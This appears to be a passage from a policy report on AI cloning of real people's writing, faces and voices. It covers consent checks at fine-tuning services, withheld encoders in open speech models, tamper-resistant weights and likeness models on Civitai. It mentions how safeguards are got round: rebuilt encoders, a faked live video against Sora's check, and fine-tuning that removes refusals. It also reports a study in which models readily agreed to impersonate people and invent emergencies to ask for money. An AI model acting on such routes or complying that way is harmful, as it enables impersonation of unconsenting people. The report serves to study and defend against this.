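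Writing style has proved hard to copy from a few samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) gave models five texts by each of 400 everyday authors and found that the imitations were closer for news articles and emails than for blogs and forum posts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six newer models on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model received three of a reviewer's texts and wrote a review of a different kind of product. The study then used software that compares writing styles to test whether the new review could be by the same author.

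Five of the models passed between 0% and 2.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. In one set of its reviews, 743 sentences matched the samples word for word, compared with 58 matches between different reviews by the real authors. Explicitly telling it not to copy barely reduced the number of matches. The test also favoured the models because it used the 100 most consistent reviewers from a pool of 2,144. A forger may not mind copying, though, since real phrases would be more convincing to someone who has never read the original messages.

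Tests with human judges are more relevant to someone worried about impersonation. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people had three-minute chats with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person, without being told which. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a short chat excerpt and a store of memories, passed as the real person in 25% of conversations. A small open model further trained on the person's messages did so in 44%. Judges identified the real person as real only 71% of the time.

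How convincing an imitation is depends a great deal on how well the judge knows the person. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had people rank a volunteer's real replies against replies from a small model that drew on ten years of the volunteer's messages. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years ranked the real replies first most often. Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer preferred the replies from one version of the model that had no extra training to the real ones.

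Wellyanto and colleagues tested the setup closest to colleague-skill, but with a far larger archive of 434,085 messages that the lead author had sent or received over about ten years. For every reply, software retrieved the 50 most relevant excerpts from the archive and added them to the prompt with a personality test and a short autobiography. Each call to the model cost about four US cents. When the system competed with one of the author's friends, both pretending to be him, another friend picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, friends correctly picked him in 13 of 20. Random guessing would produce a split at least as uneven about a third of the time in the first test and a quarter of the time in the second, so neither result is strong evidence.

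The rules of that game also helped the impostor by discouraging personal questions, such as what someone had given a friend for their birthday, which are an obvious way to expose a fake. On the other hand, the judges knew that somebody was pretending, whereas a person who gets an ordinary text message has no reason to suspect this. Some friends noticed that the system overused emojis, repeated the author's pet phrases and failed to push back when they insulted it.

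Forging someone's messages doesn't require AI. Gupta and Ishihara mention two criminal cases in which offenders sent texts in their victims' style to mislead investigators. When only humans played the game from Wellyanto and colleagues, friends successfully impersonated each other in 13 of 30 rounds. A bully who wants to forge a single message from someone they know well may therefore gain little from a language model. A model is more useful to a stranger, or to someone who wants a bot that will answer all night.

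Only one of these groups has tested persona skills directly. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, invented 50 people, generated 50 conversations between each of them and an AI assistant, and turned the conversations into skills in three ways, one of them adapted from colleague-skill. They then measured how often an agent used expressions typical of the person:

score = (skill − none) / (full profile − none)

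"None" is the rate for an agent that knows nothing about the person, and "full profile" is the rate for one given the true description. If those rates were 20% and 60%, and an agent with the skill reached 55%, the score would be (55 − 20)/(60 − 20), or about 88%. GPT 5.4 scored 88% for communication style with the best of the three methods and 42% with the one adapted from colleague-skill. The adapted method did better on personality, at 72%. A language model wrote all the conversations, so real people, whose habits are messier, are probably harder to copy.

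Most of these tests used models that are at least one generation old, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. Even by these figures, an impersonator has a reasonable chance of fooling a victim's acquaintances for a few minutes, and a better chance with people who barely know the victim.

### The same emails, two requests

If one manager uploads a year of a colleague's emails and asks for a summary, and another uploads the same emails and asks the model to reply as the colleague would, only the instructions distinguish the two requests. Some legitimate requests resemble the second, such as when a user uploads their email archive and asks for help answering mail in their own style. Such an archive can also contain many other people's messages. In the one that Wellyanto and colleagues used, the lead author had written 38.9% of the messages, and 2,949 other people were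 party to the conversations. The same upload would let the user copy anyone else who wrote enough of it.

The consent check that protects voices doesn't work as well for text. A service could ask the person to write something new and compare it with the uploaded messages, as a voice service compares a fresh reading with the sample. Wang and colleagues tested software that decides whether two texts share an author, and it was right 88% to 91% of the time on human writing. Assuming a 10% error rate in each direction, the check would turn away about 9,900 of 99,000 honest customers, compared with 495 for the Turkish voice system described earlier.

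A real service would probably do worse, because the software in that test had trained on other texts by the same people. Chat messages are also short, while Gupta and Ishihara compared reviews of about 700 words, or roughly a hundred messages of the length people typed in the imitation game. Forging the sample would be harder than forging a voice, judging by how rarely the models in their test passed. But Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 experiment in which more elaborate attacks got past such software up to 78% of the time.

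A service that wanted the colleague's consent could more easily write to the colleague and ask, since the archive usually includes their address. Distilly's documented steps don't include this. The makers of one offshoot, *wife skill*, tell users to get the wife's consent before they start, but their advice includes no way to enforce this.

Wellyanto and colleagues would put the duty on messaging platforms, which know who is in each conversation and could notify the other party, honour a refusal and withdraw access later. But software can read the copy of the messages on the user's own device without going through the platform. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search such a copy of a user's Apple Messages and send new ones. Critics objected that the other people in the conversations received no notice and had no way to opt out.

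### Refusals, labels and limits on publishing

A developer can train a model to refuse users who say they want to deceive someone by posing as a real person. Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested readily agreed to such requests, including inventing an emergency to ask for money. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Refusal is possible. Gupta and Ishihara had to drop the AI search company Perplexity from their experiment after repeated refusals. But they were only asking for product reviews, so a broad refusal also blocks harmless work.

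Whether a model refuses depends on what the user reveals. A skill for an ex-partner can carry a codename, and its layers may read like notes on a character in a novel. The provider of a hosted model sees those instructions whenever the skill runs, and Zhou and colleagues write that each package records whether it is a colleague, celebrity or relationship skill. A provider could use that record to apply stricter rules to relationship skills. But the record is in an editable file, so this would mostly catch people who weren't trying to hide anything.

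Another option is to require the bot to disclose that it is an AI, which protects people who might otherwise believe they are talking to the real person. Disclosure does little for a woman whose former partner talks to a copy of her, because he already knows it is a copy. The label is also lost when somebody pastes the bot's reply into an email or a fake screenshot. Disclosure works best when the service delivers the message. Draft Chinese rules on digital humans, which Qian and Yu (2026) discuss in *When workers become 'skills'*, would make users share responsibility with service providers for disclosure, content review and responding to risks.

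Developers and hosting sites could also restrict the publishing of bots that imitate real people. Public bots can do the most social damage, because a whole class could question a fake classmate and share its answers. On a companion-chatbot service, where users write characters for others to talk to, the operator has each character's name, description and conversations. It can block the names of celebrities, but blocking a private individual's name isn't sensible because thousands of people may share it. The operator also often can't tell whether a character is based on a real person. A surname and a school or employer are stronger evidence of that than a name alone, and a complaint from the person is stronger still.

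Zhou and colleagues recommend that submitters to colleague-skill's gallery attest to their rights and that someone review submissions and handle removals. An attestation is as weak here as it is for voices. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a removal process modelled on copyright notices, in which people file claims of "identity infringement". That would help someone who finds a public bot of themselves, but the site would need to check claims quickly, and people might file claims to remove satire. Publishing rules don't cover a copy that stays on somebody's laptop.

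### Uses worth keeping, and the people copied

Preserving know-how is the best argument for allowing these tools. When an experienced engineer leaves, the reasons behind hundreds of decisions may be recorded only in chat threads, and a file of review standards helps everyone who stays. But colleague-skill can run the work half without the personality, so an employer that needs only the know-how has little reason to imitate how the engineer talked or argued.

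Rehearsing a hard conversation with an imitation does depend on how well it captures the person's personality. Someone who plans to confront a parent or ask a difficult manager for a raise might benefit from practising, but the imitation has to push back where the real person would. Friends of the man imitated by Wellyanto and colleagues' system noticed that it did not push back as he would have. Practising with something too agreeable could leave a person less prepared.

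A copy can comfort someone who is grieving or heartbroken without being very accurate. The danger is that it provides what the real person never gave. According to Claude Marketplaces, the former-partner skill includes a rule against sudden confessions or apologies with no basis in the source material. This is a sensible safeguard, and ara.so also tells users who become too attached to seek real support. Neither measure protects the former partner, who may object to the copy existing at all.

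People who are copied have objections that making the copy more accurate wouldn't resolve. Qian and Yu argue that workers often can't refuse to have their experience turned into a skill, get no share of the benefit, and have little power to correct what the skill says in their place. They cite reports of Chinese firms using former employees' chat histories to train AI workers that continue their tasks. Employers can fairly reply that the company owns work such as design documents, but that is a poor answer for a record of how an employee behaves in an argument, which the employee never wrote as work.

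Some workers have tried to defend themselves. On 3 April 2026 a Chinese blogger announced an "anti-distillation" skill that rewrites archived documents to make them less useful to an agent, saying that nobody wants to be turned into a skill and then lose their job. Xiang and colleagues tested a related defence, rewriting a person's messages in neutral prose as they sent them. This cut the communication-style score from 87% to 7% when the skill was built in the simplest way. The score fell only from 42% to 27% with the method adapted from colleague-skill, and that skill still captured 68% of the personality traits the researchers checked. The person would also have to write in neutral prose to everyone for years, because any recipient might later decide to make a copy.

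## Fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has a better chance than anyone else of noticing a cloning attempt. It has the customer's account, the complete set of photos, recordings or messages, and the finished model, which it can test before release. Because fine-tuning already takes minutes or hours, a check adds little delay for the customer.

### A 20-photo upload

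Hawkins and colleagues found that about 20 photos are enough to train a model of a person. Suppose a man uploads 20 photos of a female coworker, without asking her, to a service that trains portrait models. Some come from the company website, some were taken at team lunches, and two are beach holiday photos that she posted online.

The service could start by checking whether the uploaded photos all show one person. Software would compute an embedding for each face and compare every photo with every other, which makes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs for a set of 20. At a false match rate of one in a million, a set showing 20 different people would contain an accidental match about once in 5,000 uploads. That rate comes from posed pictures and would be higher for snapshots. Even at one in 10,000, though, only about 2% of such sets would contain a match, and one accidental match is easy to distinguish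 from 20 photos that nearly all match each other. Missed matches do little harm, because a photo of the person in profile only has to match one or two of the other 19.

Unlike a blocklist search, this check gets no harder as the number of protected people grows. It identifies the uploads that need a consent check, which could be a small share on a service where most customers train models on drawing styles or products. It doesn't show that anything is wrong with an upload, since people use portrait trainers to copy one person.

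Next, the service could ask the customer for a live selfie and compare it with all 20 photos. If the software recognised the right person in 90% of snapshots, an honest customer would match about 18 of them and the man from the office would probably match none, so a cut-off of ten would separate the two comfortably. But the 20 comparisons aren't independent. A badly lit selfie could spoil them all, and the woman's sister might match many of the photos. The man could also try to fake a live video of her, as Reality Defender's researchers did with public figures to get past Sora's check.

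The service could then screen the photos for content that breaks its other rules, but all 20 would pass because they show a clothed woman at lunch and on a beach.

Finally, the service could test the finished model. It could generate pictures from neutral prompts and compare the face with the selfie again. It could also try prompts for nudity or humiliating scenes to see what else the model will produce. This second test mostly measures the original model, because a LoRA adapter adds a face and leaves the original weights unchanged. If the original model generates nudity, every customer's portrait model probably will too, including those of customers who only want a picture for their CV.

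In this example, only the comparison with the account holder would stop the man.

### Why content screening misses it

Family photos and office chats are harmless in themselves. The man's upload is wrong because he lacks consent, and filters cannot detect missing consent in either a training set or a single photo.

The company fal, which runs image and video models for other businesses and developers, checks for known child abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints of files with a database, according to its *Trust and Safety* page. It has also begun to join StopNCII, which does something similar for intimate pictures that victims have reported. Neither database would include ordinary photos of a colleague. The company also uses an OpenAI moderation model, whose 13 listed categories all fall under harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content or violence. The page mentions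 no check on whether the person in a customer's training photos has consented.

Language-model services have the same gap. Microsoft scans training files for harms such as hate and violence, fails the job if it finds too much, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test of the finished model in 13 categories, including bad advice, propaganda and sensitive data. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. None of the 13 covers imitating a real person. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes limits to screening fine-tuning data in general.

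If the man uploaded the woman's chat messages instead, he wouldn't need many. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and usually sees improvements from 50 to 100. In each example, someone else's message would be the prompt and her reply would be the answer. Software that compares writing styles might detect that one person wrote all the replies, but that would also be true of a shop that trains an assistant on its best salesperson's answers. Confirming that the customer wrote them is harder, because such software is wrong about one time in ten.

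Testing the finished model looks more promising for text. The operator could ask it for its name, workplace and manager. A model trained on one woman's chats might well answer with her details, whereas the shop's assistant should name the shop. The man could remove names before uploading the chats, but he would have to know about the test and remove them thoroughly.

### What services require

Voice companies have gone furthest in preventing unauthorized cloning. ElevenLabs makes its "professional" clones by fine-tuning, and ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* recommends about 30 minutes of audio. According to its *Professional Voice Cloning quickstart*, the customer uploads recordings, software separates the speakers if there are several, and the customer picks one. That voice's owner then reads aloud lines of text from an image, and training starts only after this verification.

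The order matters because the separation tool is useful for recordings of meetings and conversations. It could isolate a colleague's voice from a private talk like the one Dazhon Darien recorded with his principal, so the reading has to catch the unauthorized cloning that the tool makes easier. ElevenLabs wrote in an earlier post that the speaker has ten seconds to read the text and that the company compares the reading with the uploaded data. Half an hour of speech contains 360 five-second clips, so the company can compare the reading with far more speech than it could for an instant clone.

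ElevenLabs concedes that verification can't guarantee that a recording "truly belongs to the requester", and shows only that the requester was present and taking part. This concession is odd if the comparison works, but reasonable if the company has convincing synthetic readings in mind. According to ElevenLabs' help page *Voice Cloning*, customers can't export their clones or use them outside ElevenLabs, so the company can still switch off a clone that gets through by mistake.

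Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* describes a similar check. Before customers can add training data, they must upload a recorded consent statement that names the speaker and the company, as with Microsoft's personal voice service. Microsoft uses the recording to verify that the speaker is the person in the training data. Because the statement's wording is fixed, a forger can prepare a recording in advance, but Microsoft offers professional voice only to customers whose applications it has approved.

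A stranger cloned the voice of the late announcer Phil Sayer on Fish Audio by ticking a box. The platform also offers fine-tuned clones, which it completes only after the voice's owner passes a live check. This stricter rule protects people from the closest copies, but the clone made under the looser rule presumably still distressed Sayer's widow.

Image services mostly rely on their terms of service to prevent unauthorized cloning. fal's *Train Flux LoRAs For Portraits* requires a zip file of at least ten images, crops each one to the subject and returns a file of trained weights that the customer can download. It has no input for a selfie or a statement of consent. A default-length run costs at most $6. Since the software already locates the subject in every photo, comparing the faces would take little extra work.

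fal's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans sexual images of people who haven't consented, and makes users "fully responsible" for what they do. It also bans using someone's likeness without consent to impersonate them, but only in a commercial, defamatory, illegal or otherwise harmful manner. A further clause forbids collecting or processing a person's image in violation of their rights, which might cover the training itself. Black Forest Labs' *Website and FLUX Terms of Service* is clearer. The company, which makes the FLUX models that fal's trainer adapts, has users of its own services warrant that any identifiable person they depict has consented. Neither document describes a way to check.

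Adobe's Firefly service trains on 10 to 30 images. According to Adobe's *Train Firefly Custom Models (beta)* (updated March 2026), the software scores the set as a whole, recommends a score of at least 85 and suggests changes, such as removing images whose style doesn't match the others. So Adobe already examines the upload as a set, but for quality. For consent, the customer only confirms that they have the necessary rights and won't infringe anyone's likeness or privacy.

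According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company excludes any training image that contains people or faces, and Microsoft does the same. This rule protects everyone, as Sora's original limit on uploads did. But these models learn to interpret images, not draw them, so most customers can manage without faces. A service that trains models to generate portraits would have no images left to train on under this rule. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complains that the service skipped 1,730 of 9,443 examples, though nearly all the pictures were of plants. The service may have skipped some for other reasons, such as broken links.

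In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai similarly banned its users from publishing models designed to reproduce real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that payment processors had been pressing the site to change.

| Service | Material for training | Check on consent | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, professional clones | About 30 minutes of speech | The voice's owner reads a text aloud | Paid plans from Creator upwards |
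| Microsoft, professional voice | Recorded speech | Recorded statement, matched with the training data | Approved customers only |
| Fish Audio, professional clones | 10 to 180 minutes of speech | Live check of the voice's owner | Offered |
| fal, portrait trainer | At least 10 images | None listed; the terms ban some uses | Offered |
| Adobe, Firefly custom models | 10 to 30 images | The customer confirms their rights | Beta, for subscribers |
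| OpenAI, language models | At least 10 examples | None listed | Closed to new customers |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they were built on. Microsoft, by contrast, extended training on two older OpenAI models for its current customers in February 2026 (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila, 2026). When Tessl reported on OpenAI's decision, business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms.

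This change probably matters little for private individuals, since copying someone's writing seldom requires fine-tuning. But it means fewer text clones will pass through a company that could have looked at the training file.

### Studios and families

The rules that protect people best can inconvenience honest customers. ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* rules out making a professional clone of another person's voice "even with their consent", so that person has to make the clone in their own account and share it by a private link. A games studio with 40 voice actors would need 40 accounts, 40 verifications and about 20 hours of recordings. With Microsoft, the studio would apply once and collect a short statement from each actor.

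The actors might prefer the first arrangement, because each clone stays in the account of the person it copies. That would have been somewhat useful to the two performers who sued Lovo over voice models made from recordings they did for one-off jobs.

Film companies have used contracts instead. Metaphysic, which makes photorealistic video for studios, required each studio to obtain the consent of everyone shown in the training data, covering both the data and anything derived from it. Portnoff (2025), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, written for the child-protection charity Thorn, also reports that human moderators reviewed every item. Thorn did not verify what the company told it, and the moderators were looking for illegal or unethical material, so consent still depended on the studio's word. A studio's word is more reliable than a ticked box from an anonymous customer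 because the studio has a reputation and assets to lose. The approach suits a company with a few large clients but would not work for a website with thousands of customers paying a few dollars each.

In Thorn's report, Civitai and the image company Invoke said the pledge to clean training data didn't apply to them because they don't develop their own models, and Thorn accepted this. A service that only trains adapters for its customers could use the same argument to avoid the pledge, even though the customers' files are on its servers.

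Families can also find it hard to restore a relative's voice with these services. A woman might want to use old home videos to recreate the voice of her father, who lost his speech after a stroke. At ElevenLabs, the account would have to be his, and he would need manual verification because he couldn't read the text aloud. The videos would also contain other voices, and ElevenLabs warns that separating them leaves flaws that end up in the clone. Microsoft wants the consent statement recorded with the same equipment, surroundings and speaking style as the training data, which is impossible with old home videos. If the father had died, the own-voice rule would prevent her from cloning his voice.

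A service can be more flexible with such families if the clone never leaves its servers. It could accept a request from a named relative and disable the clone if the father or anyone else objected. A company that hands over the file has more reason to check before training, but fal hands over the file and asks its customers for less than ElevenLabs does.

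## Open-weight models: what developers hold back and what users add

When fal trains a portrait model, it gives the customer a small file that depicts one person. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone train the model to depict any person, and gives up most of the safeguards that a hosted service depends on.

Users can run a downloaded model without its filters, so Hawkins and colleagues consider filters on open image generators often ineffective. The developer also has no user accounts, payment records or counts of refused requests to act on, and can't ask for proof of consent.

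Safeguards trained into a model's weights are harder to remove. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or retrain it so that it no longer copies a particular voice. But this training only changes the weights, and a user can change them again by training the model further. The user doesn't have to know which weights matter, because training adjusts them automatically.

Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. When OpenAI closed Sora, nobody could make another video with the app. But when Hawkins and colleagues wrote their paper, people were downloading the two most popular versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion about five million times a month. Even a perfect safeguard in a later version would not have changed the copies people already had.

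Before releasing a model, the developer can leave something out of the release or make the weights hard to retrain. Afterwards, the people who run model-sharing sites are the main ones who can still intervene.

### Leaving out the encoder

A developer can publish a speech model without the encoder that processes reference recordings. Users can still generate speech, but only in voices that the developer supplies.

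In July 2025, the Paris research lab Kyutai released Kyutai TTS 1.6B, a speech model for English and French. From a ten-second sample, the full system copies the speaker's intonation and mannerisms and the quality of the recording, but Kyutai kept back the voice embedding model "to ensure people's voices are only cloned consensually". It instead gave users hundreds of ready-made voices from public speech collections and invited people to donate their own.

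Unlike a blocklist, Kyutai's collection consists of voices that anyone may use, so it protects a school principal who has never heard of Kyutai. It also avoids recognition errors because the software never has to identify the speaker.

Mistral left out a similar part when it released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. The company's paper, *Voxtral TTS* (2026), describes the complete system. An encoder splits a reference clip of 3 to 30 seconds into 12.5 frames per second and represents each frame as 37 whole numbers, one mostly for what the speaker is saying and 36 for how it sounds. A ten-second clip becomes 4,625 numbers. The model processes these numbers before the new text, then speaks the text in the same voice.

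The public weights of Mistral AI's Voxtral 4B TTS lack the encoder that processes reference recordings. According to *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model with the open-source software vLLM, a request that includes a reference recording returns an error. Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* lists 20 preset voices and directs anyone who wants a different one to the company's platform.

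Mistral sells that customisation, so it had a commercial reason to hold back the encoder, whatever it thought about misuse. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) reports that developers complained about the missing feature and about the licence, which allows only research and non-commercial use, whereas earlier Voxtral models had been free for businesses too. The motive doesn't change the protection people get now, but it does affect how long the restriction is likely to last, because a company that withholds a feature to sell it can reverse that decision when the market changes.

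So far Mistral has become stricter. In October 2026 it launched a successor to its March model, Voxtral Mini TTS 3, that customers can use only through Mistral's servers (Bartlett, 2026, *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*). Mistral AI's product documentation page *Voxtral TTS* now points new users to the successor. Copies of the March model that people have already downloaded will keep working.

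### How the missing parts came back

Other people have tried to rebuild both encoders. jspaulsen's *Unmute Encoder* is an outside developer's replica of the one Kyutai withheld. Its page gives a training score but no measure of how closely its clones match the speaker's voice, so it may work badly. For Mistral's model, daily.dev's *A guide to voice cloning on Voxtral with a missing encoder* summarises a published workaround. Few bullies could do this engineering themselves, but they don't have to if one capable person shares the result.

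A third way around a missing feature is to add it from scratch. One video-and-sound model had never let users choose a voice, but it gained voice cloning after one small addition and a short round of training.

These repairs probably matter less than the models that could clone voices from the start. One came from Kyutai itself, which trained a smaller speech model on public data so that researchers could compare it fairly with other systems. Kyutai reports a speaker similarity of 74.9% for this model, against 80.9% for the main one, and argues that because this is in line with existing systems such as Sesame's open model CSM, "it thus seems safe to open source it". People downloaded the smaller model about 185,000 times in one recent month.

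One argument for releasing a model is that it does little harm if an offender can already get an equally good clone elsewhere. This is reasonable for any one release, but every release also raises the standard that the next developer will compare against. A series of releases that each look harmless can therefore end with very good clones available to everyone.

In a separate Kyutai test on 15 English news articles, the main model scored 77.1 for similarity and CSM scored 82.5. By the reasoning on the smaller model's page, Kyutai could have published the main model's encoder as well, at least for English. In French, the main model scored 78.7, well above two hosted ElevenLabs models, at 53.1 and 63.8, and the open model Dia, at 61.1. Kyutai gives no French score for CSM. Withholding the encoder may therefore have protected French speakers more than English speakers.

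In January 2026, six months after the first release, Kyutai published Pocket TTS, which clones a voice from any audio file on the user's own computer (Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*). It has 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and needs no graphics card. On a MacBook Air, it produces speech about six times faster than a person would speak it.

Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* requires people to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before they can download it. The conditions ban cloning a voice "without explicit and lawful consent". Kyutai also offers a version without cloning that needs no sign-up, which is sensible for people who only want text-to-speech. The sign-up record might help the police, but it shows only that someone was among the thousands who obtained the model, not what they made with it.

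The requirement to give contact details is also easy to avoid. The software project OpenEnsemble has put a copy of the cloning weights on its own page, with no sign-up, so that its users can install the model more easily (OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts*). This broke no rules, because Kyutai's licence allows redistribution and OpenEnsemble repeats the ban on cloning people without consent.

Other developers place fewer conditions on users. Qwen3-TTS, from the Chinese company Alibaba, clones a voice from a few seconds of audio. Bartlett says the smaller version is 2.5 gigabytes and recommends it for home voice assistants. Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* needs a clip of five to ten seconds and works in 43 languages. Both models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software.

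The number of models like these is uncertain. 5uck1ess's *tts-bench*, a community comparison, covers 99 speech models that people can run at home. Some don't clone voices, and visitors can filter by that feature. Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), launched in September, also ranks open models on cloning. A precise count matters little because an offender needs only one working model, and F5-TTS, Qwen3-TTS, ZONOS3-Mini and Kyutai's smaller model are all available.

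### Making weights resist retraining

A developer could leave the model whole and try to make it a bad student. Ordinary training looks for weights that do useful work well. Training for tamper resistance also looks for weights from which further training towards something unwanted goes badly. In a simplified form, the developer chooses the weights θ to minimise

L = L_useful(θ) − λ · L_unwanted(θ + δ)

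L_useful is the model's error on ordinary tasks. δ is the change that a user's fine-tuning would make to the weights, and L_unwanted is the error that remains on the unwanted task after that change. The minus sign means the developer wants L_unwanted to stay large, and λ sets how much ordinary quality the developer will give up to keep it large.

To find δ, the developer has to simulate an attack by copying the model, fine-tuning the copy for a while on unwanted material and measuring how much it has learned. The developer then adjusts the original so that it would learn less from the same fine-tuning, and repeats the process. With LoRA, δ is the product BA, so the developer looks for a frozen matrix W that still can't produce a good likeness after any small correction.

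Suppose that 100 steps of fine-tuning normally cut the error on the unwanted task from 1.0 to 0.2, but only to 0.8 after hardening. If 1,000 steps still reach 0.2, the developer has only made the attack take ten times longer. According to the tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues found, training a likeness takes about 15 minutes. Ten times that is two and a half hours, which a home computer can run overnight.

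The developer also has to guess which attacks to simulate. The simulations use particular data, settings and lengths of training, and a real user can try others until one works. Unlike a hosted service, an open-weight developer can't change the defences after a successful attack, because the attacker already has the file.

Private individuals are also hard to protect because developers don't know their faces when training the model. Developers can collect examples of a subject like nudity and train against it, but to protect private individuals they would have to make the model bad at learning any new face. That would also hinder a user who wants portraits of herself, a studio working with an actor who has agreed, or a comic artist who needs an invented character to look the same on every page.

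The developer could instead let the model learn faces and harden it only against sexual content. Users could still make degrading pictures of a clothed colleague, just as they can on a hosted service that relies on content rules.

None of this would affect zero-shot cloning. Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from a recording without further training, so weights that resist training offer no protection. For voices, an open-weight developer's real choice is whether to include the cloning feature.

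Developers can also keep sexual images out of the original training data so that the model never learns to draw them, which is cheaper than hardening. Hawkins and colleagues suggest this but expect it to have a limited effect, because users can add the missing ability themselves. There is good evidence that users want to. On the sharing site Civitai, they can offer money for models and images they can't make. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analyses 4,847 of these requests and finds that 2,984 (62%) asked for LoRA adapters, which it describes as tools for steering a model towards things its makers didn't train it to do. Nearly half of the 4,847 requests were for explicit material.

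The EU's new ban on systems that make fake intimate images increases the legal risk for developers of open-weight models, because it can cover material that users obtain without significant technical modification. It is unclear whether adding a ready-made adapter counts as a significant modification.

### Thirty-four thousand models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The researchers then took a narrower set of 15,349 adapters for two families of image generator, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged from each adapter's name and description whether it depicted a real person.

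| Image generator and site | Add-ons examined | Of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14%) |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96% of the models depicting real people showed women. Flux, released in August 2024, produced better images than earlier open models. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped that month, and by December, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai were of real people. The better base model quickly led to more clones of real people, although its developer had published none of those clones.

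The study is much less informative about people with no public role. Some models carried tags such as Instagram (1,165), YouTube (504), Twitch (317) or TikTok (287). These four tags cover at most 6.6% of the models, and most people with such a tag presumably have an audience. The exception with fewer than 10,000 followers shows that a small audience can be enough to attract a stranger's attention.

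The narrower set was bound to miss nearly all private individuals because Hawkins and colleagues left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads. Few people would download a model of a school secretary, and someone who trains a model of a colleague has no reason to publish it and some reason to hide it. The researchers call their count a fraction of the whole. It still matters for private individuals because it shows that thousands of people without a laboratory have made likeness models that strangers want to use. Uploaders often needed only 20 photos.

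For ethical reasons, the researchers chose not to generate any images, so they couldn't judge how convincing the models' output was. Many of the models did come with sample images that looked like photographs.

The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 users, one of whom had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites ban such prolific uploaders, which would probably shrink the public supply quickly. But such a ban wouldn't affect the 1,397 users, almost half, who had uploaded only one model each.

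The sites' rules also had gaps. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people in it, but it hosted 197 of the models in the table, and none of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could advertise a model with sample pictures of the person clothed and hint at its other uses in the description. About one in seven of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy".

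Civitai was stricter about children, banning photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models meant to produce them. By its own count, Civitai had also blocked 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse imagery. Together with the researchers' search, that figure suggests that a site can enforce a rule about models when it chooses to.

### Paying someone else to make the model

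People who can't train a model themselves can pay someone else to do it. On Civitai, a user posts a request, called a bounty, with a description, example pictures and a reward in the site's currency. Other users submit entries, and the poster rewards one or more of them. Ghosh and colleagues collected all the requests they could find from October 2023 to January 2025. The average reward was $5.30 for non-explicit material and $6.00 for explicit material, although some posters seem to have paid extra outside the system. Posters rewarded at least one entry in 84% of cases.

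A language model sorted the requests, and a person then checked each one that seemed to involve a real individual. That left 323 requests for likenesses of real people, about 7% of the total. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men. Most of the targets were actresses, with smaller numbers of influencers, adult performers, artists and models.

The true number is probably higher. The language model refused to process the most explicit pictures, so for roughly 2,100 requests Ghosh and colleagues could use only the title and description. They would have missed any of these requests that named nobody and relied on example photos. This gap affects private individuals most, since a poster has little reason to name someone no one has heard of.

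Four requests supposedly involved the poster or the poster's spouse, and these come closest to the situation of a private individual. In three, the posters said they wanted a model of themselves. In the fourth, other users questioned whether the request was ethical, and the poster replied that the photos showed his wife. Nobody on the site could check this, and she had no way to confirm or deny it. Still, the commenters questioned the request, and fal's portrait trainer has no step that does so.

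Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly explicit, which Civitai's rules prohibited. The site put a notice on some requests for real people, reminding users that only inoffensive images were allowed and explaining how the person depicted could have the request removed. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58%). With so few explicit requests, the exact share is uncertain, but the site clearly wasn't watching them more closely than the rest.

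### After Civitai's ban

In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for content depicting real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that users kept posting them, and that some were still on the site when the team wrote up its results. Civitai evidently didn't have enough moderators or software to enforce the ban.

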